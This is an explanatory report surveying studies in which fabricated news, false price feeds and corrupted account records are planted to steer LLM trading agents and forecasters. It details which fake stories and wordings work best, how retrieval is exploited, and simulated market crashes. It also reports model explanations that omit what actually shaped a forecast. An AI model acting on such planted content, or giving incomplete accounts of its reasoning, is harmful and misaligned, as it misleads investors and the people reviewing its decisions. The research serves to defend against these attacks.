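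Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). The company does use language models to look for coordinated fake activity. It says recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. Those figures cover all spam and don't measure how much of the material aimed at AI systems stays up.

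## What does false market information do to trading agents?

False news moved the US stock market long before language models could trade. On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), though the fall was brief.

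Brokers are now opening accounts to AI agents that read the news and place orders. Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents through MCP in May 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents. An agent can place a sell order as soon as it reads one report, without waiting for a second as a human trader might.

In experiments, false information often changes what trading agents buy and sell. Its effect on their returns is much more erratic, and in several tests the attacked agent earned more.

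### A fabricated story about each of 15 companies

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent with about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each stock, the agent receives recent prices, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices and trading volume) and a selection of news. It replies with an order to buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. The attacker knows nothing about the model or its prompt, and can only post text on a site the agent's news feed draws from, such as X or Reddit.

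The researchers recorded the agent's decisions on ordinary news for 15 US stocks, then added one fabricated item and asked it to decide again. They counted an attack as successful if it changed either the action or the number of shares. The study covers about 10,000 decisions.

| What the attacker planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
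| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A claim that market sentiment has shifted | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| Instructions to the model | 14% |

Random variation doesn't explain these results, because none of the ordinary decisions changed when the researchers repeated them 150 times with nothing planted. But the researchers didn't test a placebo, such as the balanced articles that raised many of Lu and Zhang's forecasts, so some of the effect could come from adding any text at all.

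The low figure for instructions makes sense because the agent's prompt sets a trading policy, and a command to ignore that policy conflicts with it. A report of an arrest is the sort of input the agent is supposed to use under the policy. The contrast is slightly overstated, though, because one of the four kinds of instruction attack tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Leaving it out raises the figure to 16%. The attack with selected indicators also includes an order to consider nothing else, so it is partly an instruction itself.

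Two posts of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One reported a chief executive's arrest, and the other said a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not weaken this kind of attack, but those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim.

### What the agent was about to do

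Without an attack, the agent planned to buy five of the 15 stocks and hold the other ten. A fake panel of favorable indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the buy decisions, since favorable indicators mostly support a plan to buy. False events changed 69% of the hold decisions and all of the buy decisions.

In a separate test of 22 kinds of invented events, good news generally changed more decisions than bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. Good news gave the agent a reason to buy, but bad news often had no effect because the agent already planned to do nothing.

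When the agent owned the stock, no attack changed its decision. Wang and Saxena don't count that as resistance, because the agent was already going to sell in every case.

Attacks succeeded an average of 70% of the time when the agent traded aggressively and 28% when it traded conservatively. The conservative setting stopped every attack on three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, but attacks on two stocks that it planned to buy still succeeded 70% of the time.

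### The same claim with and without a source

Small changes in wording could also determine whether a false story succeeded. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%.

The evidence for this is thin, because Wang and Saxena ran each wording five times on a single stock. Other experiments also suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues found that attributing false search results to Reddit or Reuters made almost no difference. In a separate study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena found that three newer models sold 77% to 100% of the time on an unsourced report of an investigation. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to ignore an unsourced rumor.

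### Larger models, and what counts as success

The trading agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. Wang and Saxena defend the choice by arguing that news loses its value within minutes, so traders need a fast, cheap model. Their tests don't fit that argument well, because the agent worked from daily prices and its orders in the profit simulation went through at the next market opening, which would give a slower model plenty of time.

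The researchers replayed five of the strongest attacks on larger models, using five stocks. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, GPT-4o 44%, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, 45%. GPT-4o rejected the fake indicators and the fake agreement between sources, both of which conflicted with data it already had, but false events changed 93% of its decisions. False events changed only 43% of GPT-5's decisions, and it never acted on them for stocks it had no plan to trade, but fake indicators changed 60% of its decisions.

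The presentation of the fabricated text made a large difference for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main experiment, where the text was labeled as adversarial, Claude never changed its decision. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, Claude changed its decision 46% of the time, and three small models from OpenAI and Google did so 60% to 72% of the time. These tests used the 12 event stories that had worked best on the original agent, so an average story would probably change fewer decisions.

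An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision in any way, and most of the changes went the way the attacker wanted. Of 543 successful attacks using invented events, 474 produced the intended order. Another 60 used false bad news and made the agent cancel a planned purchase. Only nine pushed the agent in the wrong direction.

A changed decision doesn't necessarily cost money, though. Wang and Saxena ran the agent through two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowing. A single false item made little difference to the final balance. A sustained campaign of false good news left the agent $1,309 richer on average, mostly because of large gains on one stock, Micron. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309. Each piece of false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 in the direction the attacker chose, but whether the trade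 made money depended on market prices.

### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several copies of a model. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent, using eight stocks and one example of each kind of false information. In the chain design, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader. In the star, three analysts with different specialties report to an aggregator, which advises the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds before the trader decides.

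| Design | Changed from the single agent's clean decision | Changed from the design's own clean decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | n/a |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story appeared in an intermediate report in every run of all three team designs. The chain and star teams resisted it because the trader usually received a hedged summary and declined to act. In the debate team, the analysts' agreement apparently made the story look better supported than it was.

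Korn's debate system, by contrast, almost never settled on a false answer, but only one of its ten copies of the model received the planted document. The analysts here seem to have worked from the same feed, and discussion adds little protection if all the agents start from the same false report.

It is hard to tell how much of the star's success reflects good judgment. On ordinary news it traded as often as the single agent, which suggests it wasn't extremely cautious, but both traded only one stock in eight. The researchers also didn't test whether it would act on a true report of an arrest, and a system that ignores genuine news as readily as false news would also lose money.

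### Three days of false prices

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, attacked prices as well as news. They replayed October 2025 trading in about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks and gave each agent $5,000. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools, and a fixed-pipeline agent, which always follows the same steps.

In one test, an agent that chose its own tools received market data through a compromised MCP server. The server behaved normally until 22 October, then began returning false values.

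| Date | False prices | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Microsoft $200, Apple $100 (falls of about 60%) | Bought 5 Microsoft and 9 Apple shares, leaving $739 in cash |
| 23 October | Microsoft $520.54, Apple $258.45 | Sold everything, for a recorded balance of $5,667.75 |
| 24 October | Prices stay high | Listed 9 Apple shares it had already sold, and made no trade |

The first two decisions were reasonable given those prices, but the profit was imaginary. *TradeTrap* gives the falls as 61% for Microsoft and 60% for Apple, so the real prices on 22 October were roughly:

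Microsoft: 200 ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ $513

Apple: 100 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $250

At those prices the shares would have cost about $4,800, but the agent had only $2,639 in cash. A real broker would have charged the market price, whatever the data server returned.

Yan and colleagues think the agent made its mistake on the third day because rapid price changes made it lose track of its holdings. But the agent may instead have relied on a false record, because that day's input, according to their log, included an account reconciliation showing some shares remaining. The log also covers only one run, which isn't enough to estimate how often such an attack would work.

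### A month of fake news and false account records

Yan and colleagues also fed both kinds of agent fabricated news of crises and breakthroughs while leaving prices unchanged. The adaptive agent earned 7.8% over the month without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fabricated news. It also took bigger risks with either kind of news. Its largest holding in a single stock peaked at 39% of the portfolio without news, 80% with real news and 77% with fabricated news.

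The result for the fixed-pipeline agent is harder to interpret. It earned 5.83% with fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its clean baseline. But that baseline is 0.91% in two of their tables and 0.99% in another, so the agent earned about six times as much under attack. There is no run with real news for comparison. The clean results also differ in volatility (9.3% and 5.7%), which suggests that performance varies a good deal between runs. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed sequence of steps limits the damage from false news is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

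The most striking result in *TradeTrap*, a 61% loss, came from corrupted account records, not from false market data. The researchers altered the fixed-pipeline agent's records so that they always showed it holding a certain stock. The agent kept selling shares it didn't own, building a growing short position while the price rose, and its initial $5,000 fell to $1,929. When the adaptive agent's records always showed that it held none of a stock, it kept buying, and its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%.

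Both outcomes depended on prices rising. The experiments cover a single month and leave out trading fees, so they are a poor basis for estimating what an attack would cost over a year.

### Headlines altered for one day

An attacker can also change the text that a program reads without changing what a person sees. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tests two methods. One replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the program fails to match the headline to the stock. The other adds hidden text that makes the program read good news as bad.

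One trading system combined a price forecast with sentiment scores from FinBERT, a language model specialized in financial text. FinBERT misread 99% of headlines altered with swapped letters and 67% of those altered with hidden text.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a 14-month simulation in which researchers altered headlines on only one day. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case. The system stayed profitable, so its owner might never suspect an attack.

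One day's error can have lasting effects because an agent that misses a purchase also misses any later gains in the stock. If the stock falls instead, missing the purchase saves the agent money. An attacker who can't predict prices therefore can't count on causing the worst-case loss.

### Sixty days of altered Bitcoin news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that made small, visible changes to real Bitcoin news, such as a different figure, cause or date. The software then favored the kinds of change that had previously altered the agent's decisions. On 16 of the 60 days tested in March and April 2023 (26.67%), the agent's decision differed from the one in its clean run.

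The study also reports an exposure rate of 69%. Ren and colleagues describe this as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, but Liu and colleagues' formula measures something else:

exposure rate = fake items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved

If an attacker plants 100 fake items and the agent retrieves ten items, seven of them fake, the exposure rate is 70%, even though the agent retrieved only 7% of the fake items. The 69% exposure rate therefore means that most of what the agent retrieved was fake, yet it still made its original decision on 44 of the 60 days.

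The attack changed decisions partly by editing the agent's own prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do. Without those edits, 14 decisions changed instead of 16. The main results don't compare two clean runs, so chance may account for some of the 14. Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns reduced the number of changed decisions under the full attack from 16 to 11.

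The returns are even less informative, because the agent made so few trades that one lucky purchase can outweigh many bad ones. The agent gained 23.5% with clean news and 22.3% under attack. Under three rival attacks, which changed fewer of its decisions, it gained between 40% and 53%.

### Tracing a loss back to a headline

Some attacks raise returns, so an operator can't rely on losses to reveal false news. Finding the cause after a loss is also difficult, as Ren and colleagues illustrate with an invented example. On day 1, an agent receives a false headline about an upgrade for Nvidia and stores a favorable view of the company. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The firm starts a review on day 9, when the investment shows a loss.

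The agent based its later purchases on the stored view, so a reviewer who looks only at the news from day 5 would miss the cause. To find it, the reviewer needs the original headline with its source and arrival time, the memory entry it produced, and a log of every decision that used the entry. With a record of the model version and prompt as well, the reviewer could rerun the day 5 decision with and without the headline. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that records everything needed to reconstruct a decision.

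### Could one headline move a market?

Each trading system in these experiments operates on its own. *Fake News, Real Crashes* argues that thousands of agents read the same feeds through a few similar models, so one post could push them all into the same trade. The experiments partly support this, since the same stories changed the decisions of models from three companies. But the study didn't measure how many real agents share a feed or whether they trade together, so its warning about the wider market is conjecture.

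In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena first measured how small 2026 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google traded a holding of 300 shares. When the models sold in response to a false report of an investigation, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, a network-equipment company, by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they were shown it. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President" in the 2013 AP tweet, the models from DeepSeek and Google sold 99% and 96% of the time. With his name left in, Google's model sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. Google's model had apparently learned about that hoax in training, which wouldn't help it with a new one. OpenAI's model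 nearly always held its shares, usually noting that the report needed confirmation.

Wang and Saxena then used these decisions in a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Other traders buy when the price is too low, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar below $100. If selling continues at a steady rate, the price settles roughly where those purchases balance it:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

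Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowers the price by about $2.50. If 400 agents hold those shares and each makes a decision every four minutes, the headline reaches 14 in 15 of them, and they sell everything at their next decision. They sell about 467 shares a second, which lowers the price by about $5.80. The simulated fall was deeper, at about 9.6%, largely because the market absorbs sales less easily as prices become more volatile.

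When 100 agents followed the DeepSeek model's decisions, the false headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it caused one in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents followed.

The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never triggered in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling. A rule outside the model that froze orders after a sharp drop kept the fall to 1.1%. Automatic selling after a 3% loss was disastrous because each sale pushed other agents past the same threshold.

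The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 did so in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 still always did.

The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, and Democrats on a US House committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission about herding by trading agents. But the stock in the simulation is thinly traded, and crashing a larger market takes more agents. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts that Robinhood reported by September 2026, but those 1,500 would all have to hold the same stock, receive the same false report and react as one model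 does. Neither study has data on how many real accounts meet those conditions.

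## How far can planted news move a forecast?

False news can make a trading agent gain or lose money depending on what the market does next, so profit is a poor measure of how badly the news misled it. Forecasts are easier to score. A forecasting system asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether will become insolvent in 2025 gives a probability, which anyone can compare with the outcome at the end of the year.

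The best of these systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. In July 2026 results from ForecastBench, a public test that compares the two, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct contest at the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

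### From news articles to a probability

Lu and Zhang's forecasters work in five steps. A language model writes search queries, and a retriever finds 20 news articles from before the forecast date. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, keeps the highest-rated ones, and summarizes them as bullet points. It then reasons through the question five times, giving a probability each time. The system reports the median, so forecasts of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60 become 0.15.

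Commercial systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research a question separately, each choosing its next search based on the results of the last. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. The system then moves the final probability away from 0.5, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes a simpler system from xAI, which gives its Grok model the question and its usual search tools, then averages eight of its forecasts.

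The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

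Good forecasters do much better when they can read the news. Alur and colleagues tested a forecasting system on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When the system couldn't see the market prices, search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.085 (lower is better).

### What a few fake articles did

Lu and Zhang tested their forecasters on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and gave them an archive of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, a small language model wrote fake articles of 350 to 500 words, dated up to 20 days before the forecast. The fake articles supported a "yes" or "no" answer without mentioning forecasts or prediction markets.

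A forecast counts as flipped if it crosses 0.5 to the attacker's side, and only forecasts that started on the other side are eligible. When the planted articles supported "yes", one article per question flipped 56% of eligible forecasts, three flipped 70% and ten flipped 89%. In another test, five planted articles opposed whatever the forecaster had answered without them. They flipped 69% of forecasts from one version of the system and 73% from another.

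That 69–73% range covers only the two forecasters that run on Alibaba's Qwen, although Lu and Zhang attribute it to all three. The third, which uses a version of Llama, received only "yes" articles, and 76% of its eligible forecasts flipped. The Qwen model had written those articles, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model will read them.

On the Tether question, the forecaster raised its probability of insolvency from 0.15 to 0.95 after reading five fake articles. Tether stayed solvent, so the Brier score rose from 0.02 to 0.90. One of the articles reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which nearly answers the question by itself. The same article quoted an analyst named Jane Doe from "XYZ Investment Bank", placeholder names that a human editor would have caught at once.

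### Subtracting the effect of extra articles

Some forecasts would have flipped without slanted articles. When Lu and Zhang simply reran a forecaster, 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5. Adding five balanced articles per question pushed 30% of the forecasts that started below 0.5 above it. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, five slanted articles flipped 41% to 54% of eligible forecasts, depending on the forecaster and the direction.

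The researchers didn't run the same control with a single article. If one balanced article has an effect between that of a plain rerun and that of five balanced articles, the slant accounts for 26 to 44 of the 56 percentage points.

Balanced articles raise these forecasts because the small models seem to treat coverage of an event as evidence that it will happen. The average forecast was 0.20 when the system kept no articles and 0.46 when it kept three to five. The balanced articles also may not have been entirely neutral. The one about Tether opens with subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. If others were like it, subtracting the effect of the balanced articles understates the effect of the attack.

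### Publisher names and stricter filtering

Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles as coming from major wire services, obscure websites or the outlets that appear most often in the archive. The forecast shifted by an average of 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, respectively. The named publisher made almost no difference, but the forecaster may have had little chance to consider it, because it worked from bullet-point summaries written without instructions to include the publisher.

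Stricter filtering of articles didn't reduce the effect of planted news. One version of the forecaster kept up to ten articles with a relevance rating of at least 4. A stricter version, using the same model, kept at most five with a rating of at least 5, and its prompt warned that most such events don't happen and that single-source reports deserve skepticism. With nothing planted, the strict version forecast better, scoring 0.184 against 0.250 (lower is better). But planted "yes" articles raised its probabilities by 0.22 after subtracting the control, compared with 0.18 for the looser version.

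The attacker wrote each fake article for the question, so it looked more relevant than real news. Planted articles had an average relevance rating of 5.8, against 3.4 for genuine ones. Requiring a higher rating therefore removed genuine articles first. On average, planted articles took 3.7 of the five places in the strict version and 4.1 of the ten in the looser one.

The gap between 74% and 41% is probably exaggerated, because ten articles was only the looser version's maximum. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this version usually kept about six, which would put its planted share nearer two thirds. The strict version also had a different prompt, so the filter may not explain the whole difference in vulnerability.

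### Forecasters that were poor to begin with

Only 15% of the 500 events happened. Someone who answered 0.15 every time would have scored:

0.15 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.85 × (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.13

Before any attack, all three forecasters did worse than always forecasting the base rate, with scores of 0.184, 0.226 and 0.250. The worst did no better than always answering 0.5, and its score improved to 0.159 when it read no news. Prediction-market prices scored 0.074. A forecaster wouldn't know the exact base rate in advance, but these systems clearly overestimated the probability of "yes".

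Because of that bias, planting articles that supported "no" improved the Brier scores of the two versions that faced them, from 0.250 to 0.217 and from 0.184 to 0.177. Most of their forecasts had been too high, and the fake articles lowered them. Articles that supported "yes" worsened the same two versions' scores to 0.451 and 0.432. An operator who monitored only the Brier score could have mistaken the "no" attack for an improvement to the system.

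These results show that fake news can greatly shift the forecasts of small, credulous models, but they are weaker evidence about the systems now competing with superforecasters.

### One article and five stronger models

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar attack on five models they class as frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. A stock forecast is a percentage, such as +1.4% over five days, and counts as reversed if it crosses zero to the side the attacker wants. A prediction-market forecast counts as reversed if it crosses a probability of 0.5.

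The researchers first placed one fabricated article at the top of the five passages the forecaster read. Across the three models that ran every experiment, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it. Rates for individual models ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20. On the prediction-market questions, the article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts. The rate was higher for questions about politics (88%) and economics (83%) than sports (51%).

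Stronger models therefore offered little protection once they had read the article. A single article reversed 76% of forecasts even on 83 questions where the forecaster had started with a firm opposing view. The result therefore can't be explained by the many stock forecasts that were close to zero and easy to reverse.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article that the system had not retrieved in the same position as the fabricated one. Stock decisions were up, down or too small to act on, and prediction-market decisions were yes or no. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions, while the fabricated article changed 64% and 52%. Simply adding a document therefore accounts for about a third of the effect.

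The researchers attribute the other two thirds to the fabrication. More precisely, it comes from a dramatic claim about the very company or event being forecast. The genuine articles were ones the search had passed over, and few were likely to be as relevant. A true report of an equally large fine or lawsuit probably would, and should, move a forecast just as far.

The selection of articles also favored the attacker on stocks. The researchers kept an article only if reading it shifted a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. They dropped that requirement for the prediction-market questions, although another model still checked the strength and direction of each draft. The 74% figure may therefore be the better guide to the effect of an ordinary fake article.

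### How 17% retrieval produces 33% reversal

In a second set of tests, Zhang and Stadie added the article to an archive and let each system search for itself. A system that searched once found the article for only 17% of stock questions, yet 33% of its opposing forecasts reversed. At first glance, the article appears to have changed some forecasts even when the system didn't find it.

The explanation is that stock forecasts are unstable. When the researchers reran the forecaster with nothing planted, 17% of opposing forecasts reversed by chance, since a forecast of −0.1% can easily become +0.1%. In the attack itself, 20% reversed when the search missed the article and 76% when it found the article. Putting those together:

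0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20 ≈ 0.13 + 0.17 = 0.30

That is close to the measured 33%, although the 33% comes from a subset of 60 questions and the 76% and 20% come from the full set. More than half of the reversals happened in runs where the forecaster never read the article, and some of the others would have happened anyway. The article therefore adds only about 10 percentage points to the reversal rate, or 0.17 × (0.76 − 0.20).

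Prediction-market forecasts were much steadier, and only 5% reversed when the search missed the planted article. On political questions, a single search found the article 33% of the time, and 31% of the forecasts that opposed it reversed, nearly all because of the article.

The retriever mostly determines how often a search finds the article. Four of the five single-search systems retrieved it for 2% to 4% of stock questions. The fifth, which combined keyword matching with embeddings and a reranker, retrieved it for 15% of the full set. Publishing eight near-copies instead of one barely helped the attacker, because the copies competed with each other in the same search. Four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles, such as earnings or the wider economy, raised the rate from 25% to 59% on a smaller set of questions.

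### Systems that search many times

Zhang and Stadie rebuilt Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system from their published descriptions. Stadie also worked on the original AIA Forecaster. The AIA version used ten agents and the Grok version made eight forecasts, with six searches allowed for each agent or forecast. With so many differently worded searches, at least one usually found the planted article.

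| Questions | System | Reversed, article placed in context | Runs that found the article | Reversed, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Stocks | AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Stocks | Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | Single search | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Sports | AIA Forecaster | 31% | 88% | 22% |
| Sports | Grok system | 33% | 85% | 26% |
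| Politics | Single search | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics | AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics | Grok system | 77% | 97% | 74% |
| Economics | Single search | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| Economics | AIA Forecaster | 62% | 89% | 46% |
| Economics | Grok system | 69% | 83% | 57% |

On political questions, searching widely more than doubled the reversal rate. On stocks, the AIA version and the single search both had a reversal rate of 33%. When the researchers reran a simpler system that combined eight forecasts with nothing planted, it reversed only 9% of the time. They don't report the same test for the AIA version. If it would reverse about as rarely, the planted article accounts for about 24 of its 33 percentage points, compared with 10 for the single search.

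The Grok system's higher figure for stocks comes mainly from the model it runs on. When both rebuilt systems ran on Grok 4.20, the article reversed 96% of opposing stock forecasts in the AIA version and 93% in the Grok version. With the three other models, the figures were 54% and 60%. The article had less effect on those models when it was one passage among about 22, while Grok 4.20's forecasts matched it almost every time.

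In one run, the Grok system initially forecast a five-day gain of 1.4% for Disney, averaged over eight forecasts, seven of them positive. The planted article reported a surprise $2.5 billion fine over streaming practices. After the system's search found it, seven of the eight forecasts turned negative and the average fell to −2.4%. One forecast listed the invented fine alongside a patent injunction, a licensing threat and hot weather at the theme parks.

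The 90% retrieval rate is probably too high for the open web. Each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. Ten agents, each running six searches for five passages, could retrieve up to 300 passages, or a tenth of the smallest archives, though their results would overlap. On the open web, a heavily covered company has far more genuine news that could fill the search results instead. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, a single search found the planted article only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

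The real AIA Forecaster also searches news sources that Alur and colleagues describe as high-quality, which might not carry the fake article. That is little reassurance if the sources include paid press-release wires. Zhang and Stadie point to a fraudulent 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

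### Written reasons and unused doubts

In the single-search system, 95% of the written explanations cited the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. When they inserted fabricated evidence into a smaller forecasting model's prompt, the model concealed the evidence's influence only 2.9% of the time.

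The explanations are less reliable as a complete record of what influenced a forecast. In 23% of cases where Sarfati and colleagues removed a source that had strongly influenced a forecast, the forecast changed but the reasoning stayed the same. A reviewer therefore can't rule out the influence of a suspicious article just because the explanation doesn't mention one.

In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA version's supervisor flagged that the event rested on one wire report or was missing from other coverage. But it can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs with the article placed in context. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor stepped in 15 times in 180 runs, and 11 of those moved the forecast toward the article, after the supervisor's own searches had also returned the fake story.

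### The same accuracy, with the attacker choosing the answers

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 20 stocks will rise or fall and gets 10 right. An attacker with no inside knowledge then plants a story predicting each stock's direction, and 10 of the predictions are correct. If the forecaster follows every story, it still gets 10 right, but the attacker has chosen all 20 answers and could have placed bets before publishing.

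Something close to this happened when Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with what the shares actually did:

| Stock questions | Correct direction, nothing planted | Correct direction, article in context |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 52% |
| Article's direction turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction turned out right | 46% | 86% |

The rise from 48% to 52% could be due to chance, but the forecaster was now right mostly when the attacker was right. The pattern was similar on a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, where accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the article was wrong and rose by 29 when it was right.

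Average accuracy stays level only because the attacker is right about half the time. Lu and Zhang's "yes" articles argued for events that mostly didn't happen, and the Brier scores got much worse. In Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market tests, the article generally took the side with the lower market probability, so average accuracy probably fell there too, but they report the split only for stocks.

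If an attacker targets only one question among hundreds, the average across questions would hardly move, whichever answer the planted article supported. Comparing each forecast with a market price could catch some large errors, since the market price implied a 9% chance of Tether's insolvency while the attacked forecaster's estimate was 95%. Cassi's system already makes this comparison and has a model review large disagreements. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but they don't describe any test with planted news. A reviewing model that reads the same false article may also be misled.

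Planted news is somewhat less effective against longer-term forecasts. On the ForecastBench stock questions, one article in context reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day forecasts made from a single search. For the Grok system, the rate fell from 95% to 39%. Lu and Zhang also found that Metaculus questions, which tend to cover longer periods, were harder to flip than Polymarket questions (58% against 74%). People also have less time to check short-term forecasts before acting on them.

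### Two fake articles that disagree

An attacker might also want to make a forecast useless rather than steer it. Zhang and Stadie tried this by planting two invented articles with opposite implications for the same stock. They expected the forecaster to return a cautious figure, close to zero.

With nothing planted, 68% of the forecasts on the 41 questions were too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one fake article and 31% with two opposed articles. With two articles, the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as before the attack. Forecasts went the way the first article implied 44% of the time, down from 86% when that article appeared alone. The attacker had lost control of the direction, but the user still usually received a forecast large enough to trade on.

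For Texas Instruments, one article announced an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and the other a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. The forecast was +0.6% with neither article, +4.0% with both when the deal was listed first, and −6.5% with both when the lawsuit was first. This is an extreme case, since across all 41 questions, swapping the order changed how often the forecast followed a given article by only about nine percentage points. The content of the articles usually mattered more than their order.

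The forecasters mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but they did not hedge on the direction in any of the 614 that the researchers examined. Yu and colleagues likewise found that noticing contradictory documents did not reliably lead to safer advice. Combining many agents helped only a little. With both articles present, 61% of forecasts in the AIA version were too small to act on, compared with 76% when nothing was planted.

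Some of this apparent confidence may come from the format. The prompt required the models to give a number, and a stock forecast was a single number with no range. If +4% and −6% both seemed quite possible, a model had no good way to show that except by answering near zero. Zhang and Stadie didn't test opposed articles on the prediction-market questions, where an uncertain model could have answered 0.5.

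## What does slanted or false evidence do to strategic advice?

People often want a forecast because they have a decision to make. A company that asks whether a regulation will pass may want to know whether to invest. That decision also depends on what the company could gain or lose, its alternatives and how much risk it will accept. Two competent advisers with the same evidence can recommend different things, so researchers can't mark advice against an answer key, as they can with a question about who runs OpenAI.

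The outcome doesn't settle the matter either, because it arrives late and depends partly on luck. Ren and colleagues propose comparing an agent's stated confidence with later results. In their invented trading example, predictions the agent made with 90% confidence came true 60% of the time. Building such a record takes many finished decisions, but a company may enter a new market only once in several years.

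### An invented decision to enter a market

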